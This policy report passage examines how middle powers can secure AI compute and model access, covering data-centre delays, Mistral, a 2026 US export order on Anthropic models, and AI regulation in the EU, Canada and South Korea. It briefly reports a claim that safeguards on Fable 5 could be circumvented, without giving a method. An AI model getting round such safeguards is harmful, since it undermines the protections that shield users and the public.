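| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | 61 |

A late data centre earns nothing while its owner may already be paying interest on loans. If the owner also develops models, the delay holds back its next model. Electricity costs less than 10% of an American AI data centre's revenue, so it matters less than people often assume. Land and construction wages matter even less. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost, and they cost roughly the same everywhere.

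The biggest cause of delay for a new data centre is usually the connection to the electricity grid. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, and the grid may need new lines and transformers before it can supply that much. Permits and equipment both take time. In North America, buyers of large transformers now wait more than two years on average and sometimes up to five. Germany's grid is so congested that some developers are reportedly looking at Belgium instead. In the UK, a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere.

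Developers can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, but it costs more and pollutes. Turbines are also scarce now, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. OpenAI used on-site gas for part of its Abilene project and had the first phase running in 13 months.

These delays make the gigafactories' 18-month deadline look ambitious. At the typical German pace of 42 months, a bidder could meet it only by starting long before winning the contract or finding an unusually good site. The first phase should be easier, since a medium site needs only 15–30 megawatts at first. Expanding to at least 120 megawatts is harder, and bidders will have 12 months to do it. France has an advantage because its government has already identified sites that are ready for large data centres.

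Delay could also cost a gigafactory about as much as the public sector plans to spend on it. An estimate scaled up from the American model puts the cost of an 18-month delay to a 120-megawatt site at about $1.05 billion. The planned public contribution to a medium gigafactory is about €1 billion over its two phases, and that money buys computing time, so its value as a subsidy is smaller. The comparison is rough because European prices and revenues differ from American ones, but it supports the advice of Phillips-Robins and colleagues that governments should speed up permits and grid connections before spending on subsidies. The EU's payment rule helps a little, because operators get no public money until they open.

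### Mistral's record

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. By September 2025 it had raised about €2.8 billion in equity and loans. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, more than forty times as much.

Most of Mistral's money came from its September 2025 funding round, which raised €1.7 billion and valued the company at €11.7 billion. ASML invested €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder, with about 11%, which strengthened the company's European ownership. Mistral is a European company under European law, but some of its owners are American, including Nvidia and the venture-capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed.

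Mistral's annualized revenue was reportedly more than $400 million in February 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.8 billion, roughly 48 times what Mistral would earn in three months at its February rate.

Mistral has also started building its own data centres. In June 2025 it announced a site south of Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 chips for a 44-megawatt site in the same area, which it planned to open by mid-2026. Each of those chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they equal roughly 34,500 H100s, or 0.8% of Google's estimated compute. That is more than JUPITER has or a medium gigafactory needs when it opens. A company with customers and willing lenders can apparently get chips faster than the EU can complete a tender.

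Mistral's models were well behind the frontier at the end of 2025. The company trained Mistral Large 3, its flagship model released that December, on 3,000 Nvidia chips. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the model got roughly half as many points as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Gemini 3 Pro reasons step by step before answering and Mistral Large 3 does not. It is also a year old, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in December 2026.

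Mistral's sales depend more on giving customers control than on being at the frontier. The company publishes the parameters of many of its models and will install them on a customer's own machines, which matters to a bank or an army that doesn't want to send its data to an American cloud. France's armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use its models. Chatham House notes that Mistral criticises the "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human reasoning, while promoting itself as a frontier AI company.

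It is less certain whether Mistral can stay as close to the leaders as it is now. Leicht points out that if following the frontier costs a fixed share of what the leaders spend, the follower's bill rises with theirs, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. If that share were 10%, Mistral's equivalent of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute would be $1.5 billion a year, almost four times Mistral's reported annual revenue in early 2026. Mistral would have to keep growing very fast, find more investors like ASML, or rely on governments to buy from it, which EuroStack recommends and Leicht warns against.

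## What protects a country from losing access to foreign models?

In June 2026 a US export-control order cut every middle power off from two of the best AI models, and nothing they had in place prevented it. Access returned after 18 days, when Anthropic satisfied the US Commerce Department. The most dependable protection is probably the ability to switch quickly to another model, because that doesn't require the US government's consent. Supply contracts, deals to host data centres and threats to withhold chip machinery may also help, but mainly by giving American companies a reason to lobby their own government.

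### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026 with about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and the company considered it too dangerous for general sale. Members could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

Anthropic extended the programme to more partners abroad in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join. The next day Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The countries include India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic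 brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

That month Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards. For example, if a user asks Fable about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic planned to give Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, to Glasswing members.

An administration official told Axios that another company then claimed it could get around the safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). Officials failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access, according to *Anthropic disables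 Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

According to Brookings, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says this was the first time the US is known to have applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

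Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and that the same technique would work on other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, mocked the US government for wanting to sell advanced chips to China while refusing to let Britain use American models. The order may also have been partly a response to Mythos access for SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials said had ties to China. The host of Leicht's interview with 80,000 Hours cited a *Wired* report to that effect. If that is right, concern about a single South Korean company contributed to all the other allied countries losing access.

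Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed off the market (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer (Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic restored access worldwide by the next day.

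Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the US government approved. Wingrove and Metz report that it did so at the administration's request. So for a few weeks, the US government had a say in who could use the newest models of two leading developers.

### What allied governments could do

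Allied governments could complain to Washington and tell their staff to use other models, but only the Commerce Department could restore access, by granting a licence. Wingrove and Metz describe talks between Anthropic executives and senior American officials, and don't mention any other government playing a role.

Market rules did not help. The European Commission could not yet use its powers over general-purpose models, which let it remove a model from the market but not make a company supply one. A legal duty to supply would not have worked either, because Anthropic faced American penalties if it disobeyed the order. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is slow and poorly suited to this case, because it is meant for attempts to pressure Europe into changing a policy, and Washington was not trying to do that.

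Domestic models also gave little protection. A French company that lost access to Fable 5 could switch to Mistral, but Opus 4.8 was still available and probably better for most work. Mistral would have mattered more if the US government had cut off foreign access to all American models. No middle power had a domestic model that could replace Mythos for a security agency trying to find software flaws.

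The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so Americans lost access too. No other country fell behind them at the time, which is why Leicht, speaking while the models were still offline, called the episode a "red herring". Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once developers have such controls, a similar order could cut off everyone except Americans. The developer would then lose less revenue and have less reason to fight the order. Access was already unequal from 26 to 30 June, when selected American organisations could get Mythos 5 and allied ones could not.

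### Withholding chip machines and memory

A chokepoint is a step in the AI supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that others cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea's high-bandwidth memory is another chokepoint. Leicht's "coercion shield" relies on threats to withhold such supplies.

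Suppose Washington bars Europeans from a model and the Dutch government responds by blocking exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, would be among the first customers to suffer. It could keep using the machines it has, but it would have trouble opening new production lines. Nvidia would later get fewer chips than it had planned for, and American labs would get less compute. If the plan worked, Nvidia and the labs would then ask Washington to restore Europe's access.

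All this could take a year or more, while Anthropic switched off its models within hours. A ban on spare parts and repairs would work faster than a ban on new machines. So would a ban on memory, since every new AI chip needs new memory.

Carrying out a threat to ban exports would also hurt the country that made it. South Korean companies would lose sales to Micron, an American competitor that also makes high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML has no comparable rival, but customers that feared another ban would have more reason to fund one. One country would also bear most of the cost of a ban whose benefits many countries shared. To use invented figures, suppose an export ban costs the Netherlands €2 billion a month, while losing a frontier model costs the Dutch €0.5 billion a month and the whole EU €6 billion. The Dutch would lose by acting alone, although the EU as a whole would gain,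 at least before any American retaliation. Washington would have little reason to believe the threat unless other EU members had already agreed to compensate the Dutch.

American law covers part of this supply chain. Under the foreign direct product rules, the Commerce Department can control certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, including, Brookings notes, some chip-making equipment. Washington can use the rules to stop ASML from selling to a particular buyer, but not to force the Netherlands to approve a sale, so the Dutch could still carry out the threat. ASML would lose more sales if they did, however, because the rules would keep it from freely replacing lost customers with Chinese ones. Washington could also block the American parts ASML needs, including light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego.

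Brookings advises middle powers not to use these positions to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects that Washington could retaliate in other ways, such as through new licence conditions on AI chips or tariffs on semiconductors. It prefers making the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) makes a similar case to an American audience. It argues that because Europe helps produce American technology, Washington should offer its allies a stake in that technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

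The June order suggests that a country can't secure its access just by supplying something the United States visibly depends on. American chip companies needed Dutch machines and Korean memory on 12 June, and the Commerce Department barred Dutch and Korean users anyway. But officials expected the restrictions to last only a few weeks, so they may not have thought they were risking much. Control of a chokepoint could still deter them from a long exclusion that spared American users. Governments would first have to know which supplies the United States could not replace, and the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends mapping these dependencies across the EU.

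### Hosting data centres in return for access

Leicht's preferred protection is a deal he calls compute-for-access. A country helps an American lab get a large data centre quickly, and in return the lab promises to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He suggests building about one gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, which is about a fifth of what he thinks a frontier developer needs. A site that size would therefore matter to a lab.

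In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says a lab might agree because labs are short of computing power to serve their customers, and may also want to depend less on one country's politics and avoid local opposition to US data centres. If Washington later restricted exports, the lab would have to break its contract and might lose the use of the site, so both the lab and Nvidia would have a reason to ask for an exemption for the host country.

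Leicht would make these deals with companies rather than the US government, because the government can bring unrelated demands into a negotiation. During talks over a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025, for example, American negotiators raised food safety standards. But companies can also back out. OpenAI later withdrew from its British data-centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and has partly withdrawn from a similar project in Norway, where Microsoft has taken over. Neither project came with the guarantee Leicht proposes, so they do not show whether a lab would keep such a promise.

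Hosting a model at home would not by itself have protected a country from the June order, which applied everywhere outside the United States and so would have covered a copy of Fable 5 running in a Norwegian data centre. Anthropic already had strong reasons to get the order lifted, because it had disabled a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. That still took 18 days, so having one more data centre at stake might not have made much difference.

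Compute-for-access makes more sense if Washington wants to favour American companies for economic reasons. In that case the government has no urgent security fear, and lobbying has a better chance. For restricted models such as Mythos, Leicht thinks a country would also need to meet American security standards, which would probably include checks on its companies' ties to China.

Construction time is another problem. Leicht thinks labs would accept a wait of 18 to 24 months, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that British and German sites take much longer, even at a tenth of the capacity. However, Deutsche Telekom planned, built and launched its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich within six months, according to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026), although that site is far smaller than a gigawatt.

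A host country is also better protected when the foreign company pays for the data centre. If an American company has spent billions of dollars on one in Finland, it cannot move the building, and Finland controls the permits and the electricity. The company would risk less by leaving if the Finnish government had paid. A host should therefore prefer to offer land, permits and grid connections, and let the company finance the rest.

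### What a supply contract can cover

Most companies outside the United States buy AI through a subscription or an API, which lets their software send requests to a developer's model. The developer can change the price or withdraw the model. Leicht wants governments to negotiate national framework agreements with several developers. The agreements would cover the government's own use and set minimum terms for contracts between domestic companies and foreign developers.

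He distinguishes three risks, each with its own remedy:

| Risk | How it could happen | Leicht's remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises | A developer charges more each year, or sells a weaker model at the old price | Several suppliers, and software that can switch between their models | All the leading suppliers may raise prices together |
| Rationing | A developer uses scarce chips for training or for American customers | Suppliers in different places, and some domestic compute | Domestic chips do not help if the developer will not let its model run on them |
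| Cut-off | A government or developer ends access completely | Secure data centres for national-security work, and a developer in an allied country as a fallback | The fallback model is weaker |

Rationing is the hardest of these to prove, because if a developer cuts service and blames a chip shortage, its customers may not be able to tell whether that is the real reason. Governments also cannot stockpile next year's answers from an AI model as they can stockpile oil. A contract could give some protection by requiring the developer to treat its customers equally. For instance, if its computing power fell by 20%, it might have to cut service to Japanese and American customers by the same percentage. An independent auditor would need to see the developer's records to check that it had done so.

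A contract can reduce the harm from an American export order, though it cannot oblige an American company to break one. The developer could promise to keep older models available, give as much notice as the law allows and refund prepaid money. A promise to keep older models available would have been valuable in June, when customers could fall back on Opus 4.8.

Switching models takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify every tool that uses a frontier model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest one. A bank may know that its programmers use Fable 5 but not that its customer-service software does too. The law firm also warns that a replacement model may need new checks under a company's policies, contracts and sector rules. Completing these checks beforehand could reduce the disruption from weeks to a few hours.

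Open-weight models are the strongest fallback against a complete cut-off, because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy running on machines it does not control. Leicht says that these models are usually a generation behind the frontier and that developers may stop publishing them. If they do, a country still keeps the models it has already downloaded. It also needs chips to run them, and it can stockpile chips, unlike AI answers. Brookings recommends joint reserves of advanced chips, though these would lose value as newer ones came out.

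### Four broader strategies

Chatham House describes four pathways for middle powers that want some control over the AI they use:

| Pathway | What the country does | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one or two parts of the supply chain | The Netherlands | The important parts may change, or a foreign company may buy the local leader |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | United Arab Emirates | It has little room to object if that superpower's priorities change |
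| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining with other countries | EU | Members have to trust each other and stick together |
| Hedge | Mixes foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence is essential | Japan | It needs a lot of expertise, and its partners may become suspicious |

The June order covered all four examples, which suggests that none of these strategies prevents a sudden American ban. Hedging helps most after a ban, because a government that already works with several suppliers can switch models sooner. A ban on all American models would be much harder to hedge against. Chatham House advises governments to require compatible systems when they buy AI and to arrange replacement suppliers and emergency funding in advance.

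Of the possible protections, alignment with the United States fell furthest short of what countries expected. Japan and South Korea had already joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, but still lost access along with everyone else. The EU joined later that month, after France initially opposed the idea.

The United States may also be demanding more of countries that align with it. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that told governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, so the same wording could apply to a joint project among middle powers. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. In November, a Trump plan to upgrade the American-led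 AI alliance met resistance in Europe (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

Chatham House suggests that aligned countries write down what they owe each other and when either side may suspend access to models. Washington might not accept limits on what it can do in a security emergency, but it might accept a duty to consult allies within a few days, which would at least include them in the talks.

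A country could get more value from its specialisation by trading it for access before a crisis. Chatham House recommends agreements in which a frontier developer gets a country's special capabilities in return for long-term access to the developer's models. Much of Europe would most obviously offer its factories, but people disagree sharply about whether that would be wise.

### Would integration with American labs strengthen Europe?

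Leicht thinks American labs need partners who make physical things. He told 80,000 Hours that a lab that promises to cure cancer with AI still has to test the drugs and build plants to produce them. European, Japanese and South Korean companies could do that work, earn part of the income and make the labs depend on them to some degree. Leicht adds in *Forging a Pax Silica* that German voters may find it easier to support industrial products that run on American AI than a German attempt to build the models.

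*Europe 2031* puts more emphasis on data centres. It proposes offering American cloud companies faster permits and help with energy in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. According to his critic Cristina Caffarra, Leicht's more recent essay, *Alliance Engine*, adds a proposal for joint ventures between European manufacturers and American labs, with government support and looser rules on industrial data.

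Caffarra, a competition economist who helped start the EuroStack campaign, thinks this would leave Europe more dependent. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she says it would move Europe's dependence "from the cloud into the factory". She also rejects the term "middle power" because she thinks it casts Europe as inferior before any negotiation starts.

Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, mainly argues that a manufacturer would lose bargaining power after signing with an AI provider. To be useful across the company, a model would need to read its production data, trade secrets, contracts, prices and profit margins, and the company would then build its systems around that model and the cloud that runs it. Caffarra argues that profits go to whichever side has better alternatives, and that the manufacturer would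 no longer have any. She cites app stores as a precedent. They depend on apps, but with two stores and two million apps, each developer depends on the store far more than the store depends on that developer.

The more it costs a company to switch models, the more its current lab can charge. Suppose the best American model saves a factory €100 million a year and an open-weight model saves it €80 million. The factory should pay at most €20 million a year extra for the American model. But suppose that after a few years of using it, switching would cost €60 million. Spread over a three-year contract, that is another €20 million a year, so the lab can charge up to €40 million a year extra before the factory gains by leaving. If the factory had kept its systems easy to move and switching cost €15 million, the limit would be €25 million a year.

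The two sides disagree mostly about facts that a manufacturer could check:

| Question | Leicht and Europe 2031 | Caffarra |
|---|---|---|
| Does industry need frontier models? | Yes, weaker models would leave companies behind their competitors | Often not, because open-weight models have narrowed the gap |
| Can a factory change models later? | Yes, if it plans for this from the start | No, once one model runs throughout the company |
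| Will its data stay under its control? | Yes, in a local installation | Probably not |
| Do American labs need European partners? | Yes, for production, data and sites for data centres | Less than the partners would need them |
| Will the labs keep their promises? | Yes, because both sides would lose if the deal failed | Not for long, because contracts rarely hold as circumstances change |

Some tasks probably need frontier models more than others. Bloomberg's *AI for Industry Is Europe’s Hope to Salvage Manufacturing Edge* (2026) describes a Polish factory where software from the German company Siemens adjusts the recipe for Pringles as the ingredients change, using lasers, cameras and other sensors. This system has no obvious need for the best general model. Engineers designing a new jet engine might gain much more from one. Caffarra's argument is therefore stronger for running a production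 line than for research.

Federated training can also keep data in the factory. Each company trains a copy of a model on its own machines and shares only the changes to the model. Brookings thinks this could let competing manufacturers improve a model together without handing over their raw data. Federated training does not fully answer Caffarra's concern, because the shared model can still absorb know-how from the factory. An American lab that owned the shared model might be able to sell that know-how to the factory's competitors.

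The labs need Europe less if they have many other partners to choose from. ASML could demand good terms because it supplies something no one else can. A company that makes ordinary pumps could not, since a lab that disliked its terms would buy from a competitor in America or Japan. If thousands of such companies negotiated separately, they would be in a similar position to Caffarra's app developers. They would do better to bargain through an industry association, as long as competition law allowed it. Europe's position is somewhat stronger because American labs would have trouble working with Chinese factories for political reasons.

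The June episode supports Caffarra's view of contracts. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its foreign customers but still had to stop. If those customers had built their production lines around Fable 5, the lines might have stood still for 18 days. Leicht could reply that Washington would have acted more carefully if important American suppliers had also depended on those lines. That may be true, but the manufacturers would have to take the risk before they could find out.

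CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), from a research centre in Brussels, recommends that Europe combine the two approaches by putting its industrial strengths first while it keeps investing in every layer of AI. A manufacturer can test which approach suits it before signing with an American lab, by running the same job on an open-weight model, measuring the difference and working out what it would cost to switch. Leicht's advice suits a company if the difference is large and switching is cheap, while Caffarra's suits it if the difference is small and switching is expensive.

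## Do strict rules and domestic AI companies help or hinder each other?

A country can have both strict AI rules and domestic AI companies. France has Mistral and applies the AI Act, and South Korea passed a national AI law six months before it launched a competition to build national models. The two policies conflict when a government treats one company's success as its own. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried, mostly without success, to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act, apparently in part to protect young European developers. But a domestic developer can also help a regulator, because a threat to ban a foreign model is easier to believe if people have a decent replacement.

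### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, then called foundation models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add some. On 9 November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations, national officials in a technical committee opposed any regulation of these models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes this opposition as a sudden U-turn by France, Germany and Italy under pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

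The three governments agreed on a joint position on 18 November, according to Baker McKenzie (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported, but companies would have faced no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The governments wanted the law to cover AI systems and their uses instead of the underlying models.

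Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same case in public, arguing that the Act should stay a product-safety law and regulate applications. The company was also well connected in Paris, because Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised it and owned shares in it. That doesn't prove Mistral decided French policy. Italy took the same position without having such a prominent developer, so broader worries about competitiveness probably mattered too.

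Negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December. The table compares it with the joint paper, whose details come partly from Agence Europe.

| Issue | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the model itself | Only those in a code of conduct | Binding for all general-purpose models, with more for systemic risk |
| Role of codes | Replace legal duties | Help companies show that they meet legal duties |
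| Documentation | Published data sheets on the model, its intended uses and studies of bias | Technical documents for authorities and business customers, plus a public summary of training data |
| Sanctions | None at first | Fines and market bans, from August 2026 |
| European body | Would draw up guidelines | The AI Office, which can also investigate |

The three governments lost the main argument, over whether the duties would be binding. The Code of Practice reflected their preference for codes, and companies had a year to follow the new duties before the Commission could fine them. Transition periods are common in EU law, though, so that year may not have been a result of the joint paper. Smaller developers also got some relief, because the heaviest duties apply only above a training-compute threshold that no European model was known to have passed at the time.

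Mistral signed the Code in August 2025 and closed its largest funding round a month later, so the rules did not scare off its investors. In February 2024, soon after the deal on the Act, it had announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the talk of European champions had mainly served American companies. Whatever Mistral intended, exempting all foundation models to protect European developers would also have exempted OpenAI and Google. A size threshold would protect small developers much more precisely.

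### What the rules cost small companies

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a safety framework, testing and reports cost a developer a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2.5% of Mistral's annualised revenue in February 2026, but about 0.03% of Anthropic's at its pace in the first half of the year. Good measurements of what the AI Act has cost developers of general-purpose AI do not seem to exist yet.

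The best-known official estimates of compliance costs are for high-risk systems. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost at €6,000–7,000 for a system worth about €170,000. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality-management system might spend another €193,000–330,000 to set one up. A large company can spread that cost over dozens of products, but a start-up with only one could spend more than the product is worth. These figures are forecasts based on a draft law, and nobody has had to comply with the final high-risk rules yet.

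Evidence on the GDPR is better because economists could compare companies before and after it took effect. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente at Oxford estimated in 2022 that it reduced the profits of companies exposed to it by about 8% on average. Small technology companies lost the most, and the largest ones showed no significant effect. This supports the worry about small firms. But the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to perhaps 5 to 15 developers.

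The evidence from South Korea is weaker. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, an industry group. It found that 98% did not feel ready to comply with the Act. The survey was done a month before the law took effect, and it measured readiness, not cost. Lee adds that the Act applies equally to domestic businesses of every size, which is harder on small and medium-sized ones without legal and compliance teams.

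Many of the complaints are about vagueness. *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports that start-ups feared companies would choose safe but less innovative products because they couldn't tell what the law required. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that in November, ten months after the law took effect, a lawyer was still criticising its unclear division of duties. A government can clarify its rules without weakening them, and a precise rule may be cheaper to follow than a lenient one that companies need a lawyer to interpret.

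Domestic rules can also prepare companies for export. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that people in the Korean industry expected little extra burden when the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, partly because Korea's Basic Act was already in force. Domestic rules help in this way only where the two laws have similar requirements. Abecassis and colleagues go further and argue that middle powers could specialise in reliable AI, because banks, hospitals and other demanding customers will not use AI widely until they can trust and control it. Strict testing would then help to sell the product. This is a reasonable hope, but American developers can also sell well-tested models.

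### Does a regulator need a domestic AI industry?

If a developer reports that its model can't help with a biological weapon, the regulator has to know whether the developer tried hard enough to make it help, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. People who have trained models are better at judging this, and they need chips to run thousands of attempts or to check whether a little extra training removes a model's safeguards. A country with no AI industry has few such people to hire.

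But the industry does not have to be domestically owned. Britain's AI Security Institute hired some of its testers from the leading labs, although no British-owned company makes a frontier model. A national champion could make recruitment harder, since it would want the same few people and could pay them more. The need for expertise is therefore a good argument for public computing and well-paid testers, but a weaker one for buying shares in an AI company.

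### When is a threat to ban a foreign model believable?

A domestic developer matters more when a regulator has found a problem and the foreign developer refuses to fix it. Suppose losing the foreign model would do the country 10 units of harm, and leaving it on the market unfixed would do 6. With no replacement, a ban would do more harm than the problem, and the developer knows it. If a domestic model can replace 60% of the foreign model's value, a ban would do only 4 units of harm, so the government would gain by carrying it out. A developer that sees this will probably fix the problem, and the country then avoids the ban and its 4 units of harm.

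| Best replacement | Value of the foreign model | Share replaced | Cost of a ban | Believable if the harm is 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0% | 10 | No |
| Domestic model | 10 | 60% | 4 | Yes |
| Foreign open-weight model | 10 | 50% | 5 | Yes |
| Domestic model, after the foreign one doubles in value | 20 | 60% | 8 | No |

The third row weakens the case for a national champion. If people can already download a Chinese open-weight model that replaces half the value, the domestic model reduces the loss from a ban only from 5 to 4. It is more useful where a government can't use Chinese models, for example in its armed forces, or if their developers stop publishing them. Competing American models are also replacements, so Europe could ban one developer's model and lose fairly little while the other two stayed on sale. A domestic model is therefore most useful when all the leading developers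 resist the same rule.

The last row shows that a domestic developer has to do more than keep its share, because the loss from the missing 40% grows as the economy comes to depend on AI.

When a domestic model replaces a banned foreign one, its developer profits from the ban. If the government also owns shares in the developer, outsiders will find it hard to tell a safety decision from protectionism, and the United States could use a Section 301 investigation to call the ban discriminatory. The government would be more convincing if it gave the domestic model the same test, published both results and kept the testers independent of the ministry that holds the shares.

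### Canada: shares in a developer, no general law

Canada proposed the broad Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. David Lametti, now the country's ambassador to the United Nations, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* as "edging more towards the European model". The bill would have put duties on high-impact systems but left those systems to be defined later, and critics called it vague. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the government has since shifted its focus to sovereign capacity, coalitions on particular issues and narrower laws against specific harms.

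Most of the new money is for sovereign capacity. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer that builds models mainly for businesses and governments. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere* (2026), the company must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there by 2030. It must also keep its Canadian headquarters and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Ottawa will pay in stages and check progress, which gives it more control than Britain's small investments are likely to give Britain.

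A week later, the federal budget proposed financial support for 500 megawatts of domestic computing, along with money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026). The 500 megawatts is about a tenth of the power in Leicht's plan for a frontier developer.

Canada is also steering customers toward domestic providers without requiring them to buy Canadian. A C$1 billion fund will pay up to 80% of eligible computing costs if the provider is Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled, according to McIntyre (2026) in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*. If an American provider charges a start-up C$1 million and a Canadian one charges C$1.5 million, the full subsidy lowers the start-up's bill for the Canadian service to C$300,000, so it will almost certainly choose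 that one.

Carney said of the investment that "it is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". If a Canadian regulator later wanted to delay a Cohere model, it would be acting against a company whose growth the prime minister had promised the public. This conflict of interest did not cause the 2022 bill to fail, since the bill lapsed 21 months before the investment, but it may matter more if Ottawa reconsiders a law for general-purpose models.

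### South Korea: a general law and national models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 with 260 votes in favour, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 (Seoulz, *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act*, 2026). The law is broad but lenient. The science ministry will defer most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death (US International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The fine for a large foreign provider that fails to name the required local representative is only 20 million won, or about $15,000 (이, *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, 2026).

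The national model project began in June 2025 with the goal of reaching about 95% of the performance of the leading models. The government chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and began eliminating them in stages. In August 2026 it removed Motif Technologies. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif lost points on usability. Even so, Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the Intelligence Index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Korean developers therefore made good progress in the Basic Act's first year, but this is only weak evidence that rules and national models are compatible, because hardly anyone was enforcing the rules.

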